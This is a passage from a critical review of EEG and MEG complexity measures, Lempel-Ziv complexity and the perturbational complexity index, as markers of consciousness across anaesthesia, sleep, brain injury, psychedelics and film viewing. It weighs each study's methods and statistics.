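Schartner and colleagues reanalysed EEG from seven healthy people before, during and after propofol anaesthesia, using about 60 ten-second segments per person in each state. They calculated a single score across 25 evenly spaced electrodes and divided it by the score of a shuffled copy of the data.

All seven people had a higher average score awake than anaesthetised. In six of them the difference was large, with the two averages more than 0.8 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d > 0.8). The results were broadly the same with 5 to 100 electrodes, and anaesthesia also lowered the score within each lobe of the cortex. Mild sedation was harder to identify. Its scores were usually between the waking and anaesthetised scores, but the difference from waking was large in only four people, and the difference from anaesthesia in only three.

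Delta power, the share of the signal's power between 1 and 4 Hz, is a much simpler measure than complexity, but it separated wakefulness from anaesthesia about as well. It was much higher under anaesthesia in six of the seven people. Schartner and colleagues argue that complexity still reflects more than slow waves. Complexity distinguished mild sedation from wakefulness better than delta power did, and dividing it by the complexity of phase-randomised surrogates instead of shuffled copies made no major difference. They also found no significant correlation between the changes in delta power and complexity, but this is weak evidence because, with only seven people, a correlation has to exceed 0.75 to be significant.

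The score may also have fallen partly because the channels became more alike. Correlations between channels rose strongly under propofol in six people. The surrogates cannot rule out this explanation because the researchers drew separate random phases for each channel, which removed those correlations. Greater similarity between channels would be a real loss of differentiation, but researchers could detect it with ordinary correlation coefficients.

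Muscle activity may also have raised the waking scores, since the researchers removed only segments with obvious artefacts. It probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because complexity still fell by a large margin in five people when the researchers filtered the signals to 1–4 Hz, where muscles contribute little.

### Sleep stages

Schartner, Pigorini and colleagues (2017), in *Global and local complexity of intracranial EEG decreases during NREM sleep*, analysed recordings from ten epilepsy patients. The electrodes were inside the brain, where they pick up little muscle activity. Complexity across widely spaced channels fell substantially in all ten patients during non-REM sleep early in the night. It partly recovered in non-REM sleep late in the night, and was close to the waking level in REM sleep, when people have their most vivid dreams. Changes in spectral power alone could not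 explain these differences.

High scores in REM sleep support a link with consciousness, because people in REM sleep are unresponsive but usually experiencing something. The recovery late in the night could also support it, since people woken from non-REM sleep report more dreams as the night goes on. But slow waves also weaken over the night, which would raise the score whether or not anyone was dreaming. Epilepsy and the drugs for it can also alter brain activity, which further limits this evidence. Chang, Machnik and colleagues, in *Intracranial EEG Complexity Decreases During Seizures and Sleep*, report that complexity inside the brain also falls during seizures, which often impair consciousness.

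Two scalp EEG studies report average Lempel-Ziv complexity for every sleep stage. For *EEG Lempel-Ziv complexity varies with sleep stage* (2023), researchers in Oslo recorded 27 people with 62 electrodes. They binarised each channel at its median amplitude in eight-second windows, divided its complexity by that of a shuffled copy, and averaged the channels. For *Using long-wear electroencephalography to ascertain the variability of Lempel-Ziv Complexity (LZc) measures* (2019), Patel recorded two women at home with portable equipment, one for eight days and the other for four. She combined 19 channels into one string, using the method and code from the propofol study.

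| State | 27 people in Oslo | Woman aged 74 | Woman aged 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| N1 (lightest non-REM sleep) | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| N2 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| N3 (deepest non-REM sleep) | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| REM | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.51 |

The score falls from N1 to N3 in every column, although the Oslo averages are not comparable with the others because the methods differed. In REM sleep, the score was close to that of wakefulness in Oslo but close to that of N2 in both of Patel's participants. Neither REM result is reliable, because the Oslo recordings contained only 23 minutes of REM sleep and Patel used no dedicated eye-movement electrodes, which makes REM sleep harder to identify. The review *Cognitive Processing and EEG Complexity* finds the same disagreement in the wider literature. Complexity in REM sleep is usually higher than in non-REM sleep and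 lower than in wakefulness, but some studies place it between N1 and N2.

Whether complexity falls during sleep also depends on which frequencies the researcher includes. In *Spectral Slope and Lempel–Ziv Complexity as Robust Markers of Brain States*, complexity between 30 and 45 Hz was slightly higher in every stage of sleep than in wakefulness. Controlling for muscle activity barely changed this result. A researcher who recorded only these frequencies and used complexity to measure the level of consciousness would conclude that people are slightly more conscious asleep than awake.

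The main pattern also appears in cats. *Ketamine and sleep modulate neural complexity dynamics in cats* describes recordings from five cats with electrodes inside the brain. Lempel-Ziv complexity was lowest in non-REM sleep and similar in REM sleep and wakefulness. The cats also received three doses of ketamine, all too low to cause anaesthesia. At some electrodes, mainly in the prefrontal cortex, complexity rose at low doses and fell again as the dose approached anaesthetic levels. The response to ketamine varied much more between cats and brain areas than the response to sleep did. Where complexity rises and then falls, a low dose and a higher one can give the same score even though the animal's state is different.

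### Dreaming within one stage of sleep

Wakefulness and deep sleep differ in many ways besides experience, including muscle tone, slow waves and responsiveness. A more direct test compares people who are dreaming with people who are not, in the same stage of sleep. *EEG Lempel-Ziv complexity varies with sleep stage* reports an experiment designed to make this comparison. Participants got up three hours early and came to the laboratory that evening. An alarm woke them repeatedly during the night, and each time they described the last thing that had gone through their minds. They also rated how diverse, vivid and perceptual the experience had been, from 0 to 10.

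The main analysis used 99 awakenings from N2 sleep. Participants remembered a specific experience after 73 of them, felt they had been dreaming but could not recall the content after 16, and reported no experience after 10. The researchers measured complexity over the back of the brain, where some theories locate the areas most directly involved in experience, in the 30 seconds before the alarm. Average complexity was 0.467 for remembered dreams, 0.468 for dreams without recall and 0.461 for no experience. These differences were not significant (p = 0.79). Complexity was also not significantly related to how diverse (p = 0.84), vivid (p = 0.47) or perceptual (p = 0.94) the dreams were.

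In an earlier, smaller experiment, the same group had found higher complexity over the back of the brain when people rated their dreams as more perceptual, but they could not reproduce that result. The choice of measure did not seem to matter, since a multi-channel Lempel-Ziv score and the slope of the power spectrum gave much the same results.

The Oslo researchers give several reasons why they might have missed a real relationship. Only ten awakenings had no reported experience. Some participants may have described a dream from earlier in the night or an experience that began after the alarm, and others may have forgotten what they experienced. Complexity might also change with time spent asleep, which they did not account for. They conclude that there may be no strong relationship between average single-channel complexity and dream experience within N2, and ask whether the score reliably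 correlates with how rich an experience is.

The difference in score between remembered dreams and no experience was 0.006, and the published figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.013 to 0.025. The average score over the whole scalp fell by 0.045 from wakefulness to N2 and by the same amount from N2 to N3. Dreaming could therefore have an effect about half as large as a change of stage, but probably not one as large. If the score mainly measured whether someone was having an experience, the difference between dreaming and not dreaming should have been among the largest in the data.

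### Patients with disorders of consciousness

Some people who survive a severe brain injury open their eyes but show no sign of awareness, a condition called the vegetative state or unresponsive wakefulness syndrome. Others, called minimally conscious, show small but definite signs of awareness, such as sometimes following a command. Doctors find the two conditions hard to tell apart because a patient may be aware but unable to move, so a measure that doesn't rely on behaviour could be very useful.

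Sitt, King and colleagues (2014), in *Large scale screening of neural signatures of consciousness in patients*, tested a large set of possible EEG markers on 181 recordings. They estimated complexity with a general-purpose file compressor, so their values can't be compared with Lempel-Ziv word counts from other studies.

Complexity was among the most reliable markers of a conscious state, along with low-frequency power and a measure of information shared between electrodes. Combining the markers made it possible to classify patients automatically. This is good evidence that complexity is useful for diagnosis, but low-frequency power also performed well, so the result doesn't show that complexity provides information beyond the strength of slow waves. Maschke and colleagues' later comparison with phase-randomised surrogates suggests that complexity and low-frequency power carry much of the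 same information.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *EEG complexity correlates with residual consciousness level of disorders of consciousness*, recorded EEG from 14 minimally conscious patients, 11 patients in a vegetative state, and healthy volunteers. They applied LZ76 with a median threshold to the voltage of each of 62 channels, normalised the count by string length, and averaged the channels. They also tried permutation Lempel-Ziv complexity, which replaces the threshold with the rank order of three consecutive samples. Three samples can be ordered in six ways, so the string has six symbols instead of two.

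| Measure | Healthy | Minimally conscious | Vegetative state | p, between patient groups | Correlation with behavioural score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lempel-Ziv | 0.395 | 0.269 | 0.212 | 0.355 | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Permutation Lempel-Ziv | 0.913 | 0.857 | 0.806 | 0.001 | 0.54 |

According to the abstract, both measures significantly distinguished all three groups. But the whole-scalp average of ordinary Lempel-Ziv complexity did not differ significantly between the two patient groups, although values at some individual electrodes did. Liu and colleagues suggest that using a single threshold discards small, fast fluctuations on top of large, slow waves, whereas using the order of neighbouring samples preserves them.

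The advantage of the permutation method is less certain than it appears from the p-values. If Liu and colleagues' reported spreads are standard deviations, the two groups of patients were about 1.0 standard deviations apart on the ordinary score and 1.4 on the permutation score. Both differences are large, and in a sample of 25, a modest difference in effect size can determine which measure reaches significance. Liu and colleagues did not test directly whether one difference was larger than the other. They also did not use phase-randomised surrogates, so the spectrum could explain either result.

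The clearest difference in the data is between patients and healthy volunteers, but this comparison is the least useful to a doctor, who can tell the two groups apart without an EEG. The groups also differ in brain damage, medical care and muscle activity, not just in awareness.

### Ketamine, LSD and psilocybin

If a low score indicates reduced consciousness, a score above the waking level might indicate more of it. Schartner, Carhart-Harris and colleagues (2017), in *Increased spontaneous MEG signal diversity for psychoactive doses*, tested this with MEG recordings from three earlier experiments in which people rested with their eyes open. Nineteen had received a low dose of ketamine, 15 LSD and 14 psilocybin, and all had also taken a placebo. The researchers estimated activity at 90 places in the brain and divided it into two-second segments. They removed everything above 30 Hz to reduce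 interference from muscle activity, binarised the amplitudes at their mean, and counted LZ78 phrases.

The clearest effect came from scoring each brain location separately and normalising the score by phase-randomised copies of the signal. This score was higher on the drug than on placebo in all 19 people who took ketamine, 14 of the 15 who took LSD and 12 of the 14 who took psilocybin. The group difference was significant for ketamine and LSD. For psilocybin it was not significant on any measure, although the paper's abstract describes reliable increases for all three drugs. The two people whose scores did not rise on psilocybin had reported the weakest effects from it.

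Effects in individual participants were generally smaller after phase normalisation, so changes in the power spectrum caused part of the increase. All three drugs weakened alpha activity (8–15 Hz in this study), a regular rhythm that is usually strong at the back of the brain. Complexity increased most in the same region. Because the surrogates have the same alpha power as the original recordings, weaker alpha cannot explain the increase that remains after normalisation.

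#### Ratings of the experience

Participants also rated 14 aspects of their experience, such as whether things looked strange or their sense of self dissolved. For ketamine and psilocybin, the average rating had a correlation above 0.5 with the increase in single-channel complexity. For LSD, only a rating taken inside the scanner had a correlation that high. The LSD questionnaire covered the peak of the experience, which came about two hours before the recording, and this may explain its weaker results.

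These correlations are suggestive at best. The researchers compared three complexity measures with 16 ratings for each drug, 144 pairs in all. In samples this small, chance alone would produce a correlation above 0.5 in about four of those pairs. People also use rating scales differently, as the researchers acknowledge. Following one person over time avoids that problem. *EEG Lempel-Ziv complexity varies with sleep stage* cites a 2019 study by Timmermann and colleagues that did this and found that complexity rose and fell with the reported intensity of a psychedelic experience. Even then, the drug's concentration in the brain could drive both complexity and intensity without one depending on the other.

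#### What a higher score could mean

The psychedelic state ranks above ordinary wakefulness on a scale based only on signal diversity. Schartner and colleagues warn against simply calling it a higher state of consciousness. It could instead differ in content, or involve more irregular brain activity that contributes nothing to experience.

*Increased signal diversity/complexity of spontaneous EEG, but not evoked EEG responses* reports that complexity scores differed significantly between eyes open and eyes closed, both on ketamine and in normal wakefulness. Someone who closes their eyes sees less and produces more alpha activity, but few people would say they have become less conscious. Two waking scores can therefore differ because of the content of experience or the rhythm of brain activity, without any change in the level of consciousness.

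Ketamine and psilocybin raise the complexity of spontaneous brain activity, but not the complexity of the brain's response to a magnetic pulse. *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness* suggests that under psilocybin, brain regions that normally share a common input may become more independent of one another, which would make the combined recording more varied. This cannot directly explain why the MEG effect was strongest in single channels, because a single-channel score does not depend on how similar two regions are. Losing a shared rhythm might also make each region's activity more irregular, but these recordings can't show whether that happened.

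The drugs clearly change experience and usually raise the score. Participants reported unusual experiences, which is good evidence that the content of their consciousness changed. The evidence that its level changed is weaker, because nobody has an independent way to check whether a person is more conscious than normal. Random activity could also account for some of the increase in the score.

### Films and television noise

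Experiments with images can test whether brain complexity follows the meaning of a stimulus or its randomness. Boly, Sasai and colleagues (2015), in *Stimulus Set Meaningfulness and Neurophysiological Differentiation*, showed six people three versions of a four-minute sequence from Charlie Chaplin's *City Lights*: the original, one cut into four-second pieces and shuffled, and one with the pixels scrambled to look like television static. Successive frames of the static differ as much as frames of a film, but viewers have nearly the same experience throughout.

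Each person watched each version 30 times during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity. For every time point and each of about 94,000 small volumes of the brain (voxels), the researchers tested whether the signal differed consistently from a baseline across the 30 viewings. A significant difference became a 1 and anything else a 0. This removed most spontaneous activity, because random fluctuations do not recur at the same moment in every viewing. They ran the analysis with two baselines, a black screen and the average signal during the same sequence:

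| Lempel-Ziv complexity | Film | Shuffled film | Television noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images (raw value) | 1,356 | 1,773 | 2,976 |
| Brain, compared with a black screen | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Brain, compared with the sequence average | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.05 |

The brain values are averages over the six people, with each person's values first divided by their highest. The noise was more than twice as hard to compress as the film, but the brain's response to the noise was much easier to compress than its response to the film. The order was the same in all six people with the sequence average as baseline, and in five of six with the black screen. So the complexity of a brain response does not simply increase with the complexity of the input.

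Boly and colleagues chose not to divide by source entropy. In their earlier work with magnetic pulses, this division corrected for differences in stimulation and in the person's state. In the film experiment, all participants were awake and the three versions had similar average intensity. The researchers wanted to know how many different patterns each version produced in absolute terms, rather than relative to source entropy.

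Without the division, the score also depends on how much of the brain responds, because a matrix of mostly zeros compresses well. In a separate comparison with a black screen, the film significantly activated 907 voxels and the noise only 104. Boly and colleagues acknowledge that the number of active voxels could also have distinguished the three versions. Their result could therefore reflect a larger response to the film, a more varied one, or both. Eye movements might also contribute, because a film, unlike noise, tends to guide the gaze along a similar path at each viewing, which would produce consistent activity.

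Measures of integration were also higher for more meaningful stimuli, although the researchers call these measures extremely undersampled approximations. Participants were fully awake in every condition, so the differences in complexity relate to what they experienced, not whether they were conscious.

Other experiments do not show this sensitivity to content. *EEG Lempel-Ziv complexity varies with sleep stage* mentions a 2018 study by Bola and colleagues, who played book excerpts at different rates and found no effect on Lempel-Ziv complexity. The difference may arise because Boly and colleagues kept only the activity that recurred over 30 viewings, whereas a score for a single recording also includes ongoing activity unrelated to the stimulus.

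### Variation during ordinary wakefulness

Most studies represent wakefulness with a few minutes of rest, which assumes the score is fairly stable while a person is awake. Patel tested this assumption with the home recordings, which included 74 hours of wakefulness from one participant and 45 from the other. The older woman had come to a hospital for tests that ruled out epilepsy, and the younger was a healthy volunteer.

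Ten-second scores varied widely around the waking averages of 0.67 and 0.64, with standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.08. Very low scores were more common than very high ones. Even five-minute averages sometimes dropped as far as 0.19 and 0.27 while both women were awake, well below their averages for deep sleep.

Daily averages differed less, ranging from 0.65 to 0.70 in the older woman and from 0.63 to 0.65 in the younger. Patel reports statistically significant differences between days for both women, but with more than a thousand segments on every day, even tiny differences reach significance. The older woman's average fell by 0.15 from wakefulness to deep sleep, three times the range of her daily averages.

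Patel concludes that the score may not indicate the level of consciousness. The lowest values are weak support for this, because they may come from poor recordings. The participants moved around freely, and the processing removed mains interference and slow drift but not movement artefacts. Large, slow artefacts make a signal easier to compress, which is consistent with the excess of low scores. Such artefacts are still a practical problem, since bedside equipment would record them too. Two participants are also too few to show how much people in general vary.

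### Accuracy for groups and for individuals

A score whose average differs between groups may still misclassify individual people. In the propofol study, a single threshold separated all seven people's average waking scores from their average anaesthetised scores. But Schartner and colleagues chose the threshold after seeing those scores and did not test it on anyone else. Each average also came from about ten minutes of clean recording, which made it much more stable than a score from one ten-second segment.

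The Oslo figures allow a rough estimate of how often a threshold would misclassify recordings. Scores had a standard deviation of 0.027 between people and 0.022 between recordings of the same person. If both kinds of variation are normally distributed, a single threshold for everybody, set halfway between the averages for wakefulness and N3, would misclassify about 10 per cent of recordings. For wakefulness and N2, the figure would be 26 per cent. Adjusting the threshold to each person's usual scores would reduce these error rates to about 2 and 15 per cent. Real error rates would be higher for short recordings, because this calculation leaves out variation from one moment to the next.

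A personal baseline is even more necessary in the fMRI experiment. With the black screen as baseline, raw complexity for the original film ranged from 1,399 in one participant to 16,368 in another. One person's response to television noise scored 8,956, more than six times another person's response to the film. The order of the three versions was fairly consistent within each person, but a raw value alone could not show which version someone had watched.

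Anaesthetists can compare recordings from a patient before and after giving the drug, and sleep researchers can compare recordings from the same person asleep and awake. Doctors treating a patient with a brain injury rarely have an EEG from before the injury, so they have to compare the patient with other people, which has a higher error rate than comparing recordings from the same person.

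## Evidence from stimulating the brain and compressing the response

Casali and colleagues designed the perturbational complexity index (PCI) to be comparable between people, so that doctors can use it without an earlier EEG from the patient. They send many magnetic pulses into the cortex, average the brain's responses, and compress the average.

### How PCI works

The procedure has six steps:

1. A coil on the scalp delivers about 200 pulses to one place in the cortex while 60 electrodes record the EEG. A navigation system that uses the person's brain scan keeps the coil on target.
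2. The researcher lines up the recordings at the moment of each pulse and averages them.
3. A model of the head estimates which currents in the cortex could have produced the averaged voltages.
4. A statistical test compares the current at each cortical source with its activity before the pulse. Each significant response becomes a 1 in the matrix, and everything else becomes a 0.
5. The researcher sorts the sources by their total activity and counts the Lempel-Ziv words in the matrix.
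6. Dividing this count by the approximate count for a random matrix with the same proportion of ones gives the score.

Noise is hard to compress, so the responses are averaged to reduce it. Ongoing brain activity and muscle activity have no fixed timing relative to the pulse, so averaging shrinks them by a factor of the square root of the number of recordings. With 150 recordings, 20-microvolt fluctuations shrink to about 1.6 microvolts, while a 5-microvolt response that arrives at the same time after each pulse stays at 5. White noise scores about 1 as a spontaneous signal, but after averaging it would leave almost no significant responses to compress.

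Averaging doesn't remove artefacts that the pulse causes. The coil makes a loud click, which the brain responds to, and the pulse can make scalp muscles twitch. In the psilocybin experiment, *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness*, participants heard masking noise through earphones, and the researchers stimulated near the midline of the head, where muscle artefacts are smaller.

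The significance test used for PCI also excludes most noise. In a channel that records only noise, the test turns very few values into ones, whereas a threshold at the channel's average turns about half of them into ones.

Stimulating a single place makes the score depend on connections within the brain. One electrode on each of four people's heads would produce a varied spontaneous recording, but a pulse to one person would evoke no response in the other three. Two brain areas can also fluctuate together because a third area drives both, but a pulse to one reaches the other only if a route connects them.

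PCI can be low because the pulse affects only the area around it, so the ones fill only a few rows of the matrix. It can also be low because the pulse affects the whole cortex in the same way, so the ones fill many rows that resemble one another. Casali and colleagues found both patterns in one volunteer. A pulse of 90 volts per metre gave a PCI of 0.51 when the volunteer was awake. In non-REM sleep, the same pulse caused a brief, local response with a PCI of 0.21. Increasing the pulse to 160 volts per metre set off a slow wave across much of the cortex, but PCI rose only to 0.23.

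PCI doesn't test every aspect of integration. A varied response far from the pulse shows that signals spread from the stimulated area, but not that any return. According to integrated information theory, a purely one-way network has no integrated information, yet such a network could respond in a varied way. This limitation matters less in the human cortex, where connected areas usually send signals in both directions.

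#### Why the response becomes simpler

In the 2013 data, PCI grew at a similar rate in every state immediately after the pulse. About 100 milliseconds later, it was still growing in people who were awake but had levelled off in people who had lost consciousness.

*Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods disrupt causality and complexity in the brain* suggests why PCI is low in unresponsive patients. In deep sleep, groups of neurons regularly fall silent for a fraction of a second, called an OFF-period. A magnetic pulse can trigger a similar silence in unresponsive patients. PCI stopped growing after an average of 197 milliseconds in these patients and 272 milliseconds in healthy, awake people. The earlier a patient's OFF-period came, the earlier PCI stopped growing (R² = 0.46). This correlation across patients does not prove that the silence caused the low scores, but it fits the idea that silent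 neurons cannot pass the response on.

### The results from 2013

Casali and colleagues analysed 208 sessions from 32 healthy people and 20 patients with brain injuries. Some sessions came from earlier experiments and the rest were new.

| State | People | Range of PCI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, awake | 32 | 0.44–0.67 | 0.55 |
| Light to moderate propofol sedation | 6 | 0.34–0.42 | 0.39 |
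| Non-REM sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.24 |
| Midazolam, unresponsive | 6 | 0.23–0.31 | 0.28 |
| Propofol, unresponsive | 6 | 0.13–0.30 | 0.23 |
| Xenon, unresponsive | 6 | 0.12–0.31 | 0.23 |
| Locked-in syndrome | 2 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57 |
| Emerged from the minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 | 0.43 |
| Minimally conscious | 6 | 0.32–0.49 | 0.39 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19–0.31 | 0.24 |

Every score from an awake healthy person was higher than every score from an unconscious one. The three anaesthetics act on the brain in different ways, so a side effect of one drug is unlikely to explain the low scores. One volunteer scored 0.46 in REM sleep and reported a dream on waking. The two patients with locked-in syndrome, who were fully aware but could communicate only with their eyes, scored as high as awake healthy people.

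Neither the place nor the strength of the stimulation had a significant effect on PCI in healthy people who were awake. Whether their eyes were open or closed made no difference either, although spontaneous Lempel-Ziv complexity usually falls when people close their eyes.

In healthy people, there was a wide gap between the highest unconscious score (0.31) and the lowest waking score (0.44). Among the patients, the gap between the highest score in the vegetative state (0.31) and the lowest in a minimally conscious patient (0.32) was only 0.01. Scores varied by much more than this within each group. Although the scores separated the two diagnoses perfectly, they could easily have overlapped in a larger sample, which Casali and colleagues called for.

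### Fixing a cut-off

Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, set the boundary using people who could say whether they had been conscious. This benchmark group consisted of 102 healthy volunteers and 48 patients with brain injuries who could communicate. It covered three kinds of state:

- conscious wakefulness
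- disconnected consciousness, in which people do not respond but later report an experience, such as a dream in REM sleep or under ketamine
- unconsciousness, in which people in non-REM sleep or under an anaesthetic have nothing to report when they wake

The researchers found that a PCI cut-off of 0.31 best separated conscious from unconscious conditions, with 100 per cent sensitivity and specificity. They used each person's highest PCI, because a low value from one place may mean only that the pulse was ineffective there.

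These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the cut-off to fit the same 150 people. In a separate test on patients who could not communicate, 36 of the 38 who were minimally conscious (94.7 per cent) scored above the cut-off. With a sample of this size, the true sensitivity could plausibly be between about 82 and 99 per cent.

Later studies have found similar rates. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* applied the published cut-off to new patients and reported a sensitivity of 92 per cent. PCI did not differ significantly between minimally conscious patients with more complex behaviour, such as following commands, and those with only simpler signs of awareness, which suggests that PCI does not simply measure how much a patient can do.

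Spontaneous EEG can be misleading in the same patients. In *Dissociations between spontaneous EEG features and the Perturbational Complexity Index*, Casarotto, Hassan and colleagues found minimally conscious patients whose EEG was dominated by slow delta waves, with very little alpha activity. A score based on the spectrum would probably place these patients close to deep sleep, but PCI indicated a capacity for consciousness in every minimally conscious patient tested.

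### Patients who cannot report

Nine of the 43 patients in a vegetative state also scored above the cut-off. Casarotto and colleagues suggest that these patients may have a capacity for consciousness that their behaviour does not reveal. Some or all of the nine high scores could instead be false positives.

Taking the highest of several scores makes false positives more likely. In the 2013 data, healthy people who had lost consciousness had an average PCI of 0.23 with a standard deviation of 0.04, so if scores were normally distributed, about 2 per cent of single scores would be above 0.31. The 81 patients had about three measurements each. If these were independent, about 7 per cent of unconscious patients, or three of the 43, would exceed the cut-off at least once. Nine did, so chance variation of this size probably does not explain all the high scores.

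However, this calculation assumes that unconscious patients with brain injuries have the same range of scores as healthy people who are asleep or anaesthetised. The benchmark cannot test this assumption, because its patients with brain injuries were all conscious and its unconscious cases all came from healthy brains. It does support the claim that a conscious person with a brain injury can have a high PCI. Researchers cannot easily add people with severe brain injuries who are known to be unconscious, because a patient who never recovers can't confirm that there was no experience.

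In the calibration, people also count as unconscious if they report no experience afterwards, although they may have had one and forgotten it. If that happened often in non-REM sleep or under propofol, some conscious states have scores below 0.31, and a low score in a patient is weaker evidence of unconsciousness. PCI might then measure something closer to the ability to form a reportable memory. REM dreams are an imperfect check on this, because the benchmark included only remembered dreams.

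Researchers can look for indirect support in the patients' later recovery. If those with high scores recover more often, PCI must detect something that behavioural tests miss. But recovery months later doesn't show that a patient was already aware during the recording. Healthier brain tissue might raise PCI and improve recovery without any awareness at the time.

Low scores can also be wrong. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* (Bai, Xia and colleagues, 2016) describes a 47-year-old woman who was diagnosed as minimally conscious from her behaviour but had a PCI of 0.28. After 20 daily sessions of treatment with repeated magnetic stimulation, her PCI was 0.37 and she could follow simple commands. The first score may have been a false negative, or she may have been less aware during that recording than during the behavioural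 test. The case also can't show that the treatment caused her recovery, because there was only one patient and no untreated comparison.

PCI is also unreliable when the pulse hits damaged tissue, which may not respond at all. Casali and colleagues avoided visible lesions and aimed at up to four sites in each patient, although skull defects and drains ruled out some sites. Most later work has involved patients weeks or years after their injury. *Covert brain complexity in the intensive care unit* describes a first use of PCI in one critically ill patient soon after the injury, when families and doctors may have to decide whether to continue treatment.

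### How much depends on Lempel-Ziv compression

PCI needs at least 60 EEG channels, a model of the head and a demanding statistical test, which limits its use outside research hospitals. A faster version from 2019, PCI-ST ("ST" for "state transitions"), uses neither source reconstruction nor Lempel-Ziv compression.

PCI-ST first breaks the averaged response into principal components. Each component is a fixed pattern across the electrodes whose strength changes over time. If activity rises and falls together across the whole cortex, one component captures nearly all of the response, but it takes several to capture a response that differs between areas. The method keeps only the components that are strong relative to the activity before the pulse.

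It then counts how often each component changes state. Two moments count as different states if the component's values at those moments are further apart than a threshold ε. A component that fluctuates widely after the pulse makes many transitions, while one that drifts slowly back to its resting value makes few. The score is

PCI-ST = Σ max [T_response(ε) − k × T_baseline(ε)],

where T is the average number of transitions, k is a constant slightly above 1, and the sum covers all the components. For each component, the method uses the ε that gives the largest difference between response and baseline. More components and more transitions both raise the score. It has no fixed upper limit of 1, so the cut-off of 0.31 does not apply.

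According to the review *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, PCI-ST had a sensitivity of 91.9 per cent in patients, slightly below that of the original PCI. The difference would amount to one person in a group of 38 patients. PCI-ST also gave high scores to some patients in a vegetative state. The review adds that later studies used PCI-ST to predict recovery, and that it worked best on activity between 9 and 12 Hz.

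The close agreement suggests that PCI's accuracy comes mainly from the pulse and the averaging, and that a different measure of variety works nearly as well. This weakens any argument that PCI's success shows a special link between consciousness and Lempel-Ziv compression. The same algorithm loses the advantages of stimulation when it is applied to spontaneous activity, so its accuracy in PCI is no guide to its accuracy there.

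### Psilocybin and ketamine

Psychedelics offer a way to test whether PCI and spontaneous complexity measure the same property. In *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness*, 25 volunteers took psilocybin and a placebo two weeks apart. The study was double-blind, although the effects of psilocybin are hard to disguise. Three volunteers responded too weakly to the TMS pulse, so the researchers analysed the other 22. Most of them took 15 or 20 milligrams, depending on their weight.

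An hour after the dose, the researchers recorded five minutes of spontaneous EEG with eyes open and five with eyes closed. They then delivered 200 pulses each to the premotor, motor and somatosensory cortex. PCI did not change significantly at any site, although its average was slightly higher on psilocybin. PCI-ST did not change significantly either.

Spontaneous complexity across all channels (LZc) increased on psilocybin when participants had their eyes closed (p < 0.001), but not when their eyes were open. Closing their eyes lowered LZc on placebo and made no significant difference on psilocybin. Much of the increase probably came from weaker rhythms, since LZc was higher in people with less alpha activity, and only a few scattered channels still showed a drug effect after normalisation by phase-randomised surrogates.

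The contrast with PCI is less direct because participants kept their eyes open during the pulses, and LZc did not increase significantly with eyes open either. Single-channel complexity did increase at some electrodes in that condition, so the drug had some effect. A direct comparison would also require measuring PCI with eyes closed.

The ketamine experiment in *Increased signal diversity/complexity of spontaneous EEG, but not evoked EEG responses* had already found the same difference between the two measures, with fewer participants and a dose too low for anaesthesia. Ketamine and psilocybin act on different receptors, which makes the result less likely to be specific to one drug. In both cases, the lack of a significant change does not rule out a small one. An experiment with 22 people has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if the average change is at least about 0.6 times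 the standard deviation of the individual changes.

#### What the difference means

One interpretation is that PCI measures the brain's capacity for consciousness, while spontaneous complexity is more closely related to the content of experience. The first claim has some support, since PCI is high in waking, dreaming and locked-in people despite their very different experiences. The second has less support, because in the psilocybin experiment no correlation between changes in either measure and participants' ratings of their experience reached 0.5.

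A simpler explanation is that PCI is calculated from the average response to many pulses. If a drug made the brain respond a little differently to each pulse, the individual responses would be more varied, but their average would contain only what they have in common, so PCI could stay the same or even fall. Spontaneous complexity, unlike PCI, includes variation that never repeats. A stable PCI therefore shows that the reproducible part of the response is as varied as before, but it doesn't show whether the rest is noise or contributes to the experience.

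Psilocybin did increase the power of the response between 10 and 25 Hz when the researchers stimulated the motor cortex. After stimulation of the premotor cortex, changes in this power had a correlation of −0.92 with ratings of bliss. This correlation is surprisingly strong, but it needs replication because the researchers compared many features of the EEG with 11 ratings. PCI does not depend on how far a response exceeds the statistical threshold, so a change in power would not affect it if the pattern of ones and zeros stayed the same.

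LZc and PCI are not interchangeable. A higher LZc under a psychedelic is not evidence that PCI would be higher too, and the stable PCI does not support the idea that psychedelics raise the level of consciousness above normal wakefulness. PCI might have little room to increase in healthy, awake people, although their usual scores of about 0.55 are well below 1.

### Ketamine anaesthesia

People can dream under ketamine anaesthesia, so researchers can use the drug to separate consciousness from behaviour. Breyton and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 15 healthy volunteers received propofol, xenon or ketamine, with five people for each drug. All 15 stopped responding, but the five who received ketamine later described dreams, while the other ten reported no experience.

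PCI was above 0.31 in everyone who was awake or on ketamine, and below 0.31 in everyone on propofol or xenon. PCI therefore tracked reports of experience rather than responsiveness. But the reports split exactly by drug, so any difference between ketamine and the other two drugs could also have separated the groups. A stronger test would compare people who dreamed with people who did not, all on the same drug at the same dose.

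The Lempel-Ziv complexity of spontaneous activity was less consistent. It separated wakefulness from anaesthesia in all five people on propofol, but values for the two conditions overlapped in two of the five on xenon. On ketamine, complexity was higher than in wakefulness in two people, lower in two and about the same in one.

### Replacing the pulse

Two groups of researchers have tried to obtain the information in PCI from spontaneous activity, which any hospital with an EEG machine could record.

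Breyton and colleagues started with a computer model of 84 brain regions in which they could adjust how strongly the regions influenced one another. When the influence was weak, a simulated pulse barely changed the complexity of the activity. When it was strong, the regions settled into a fixed pattern that the pulse hardly disturbed. At intermediate strengths, a pulse could raise complexity as much as fivefold.

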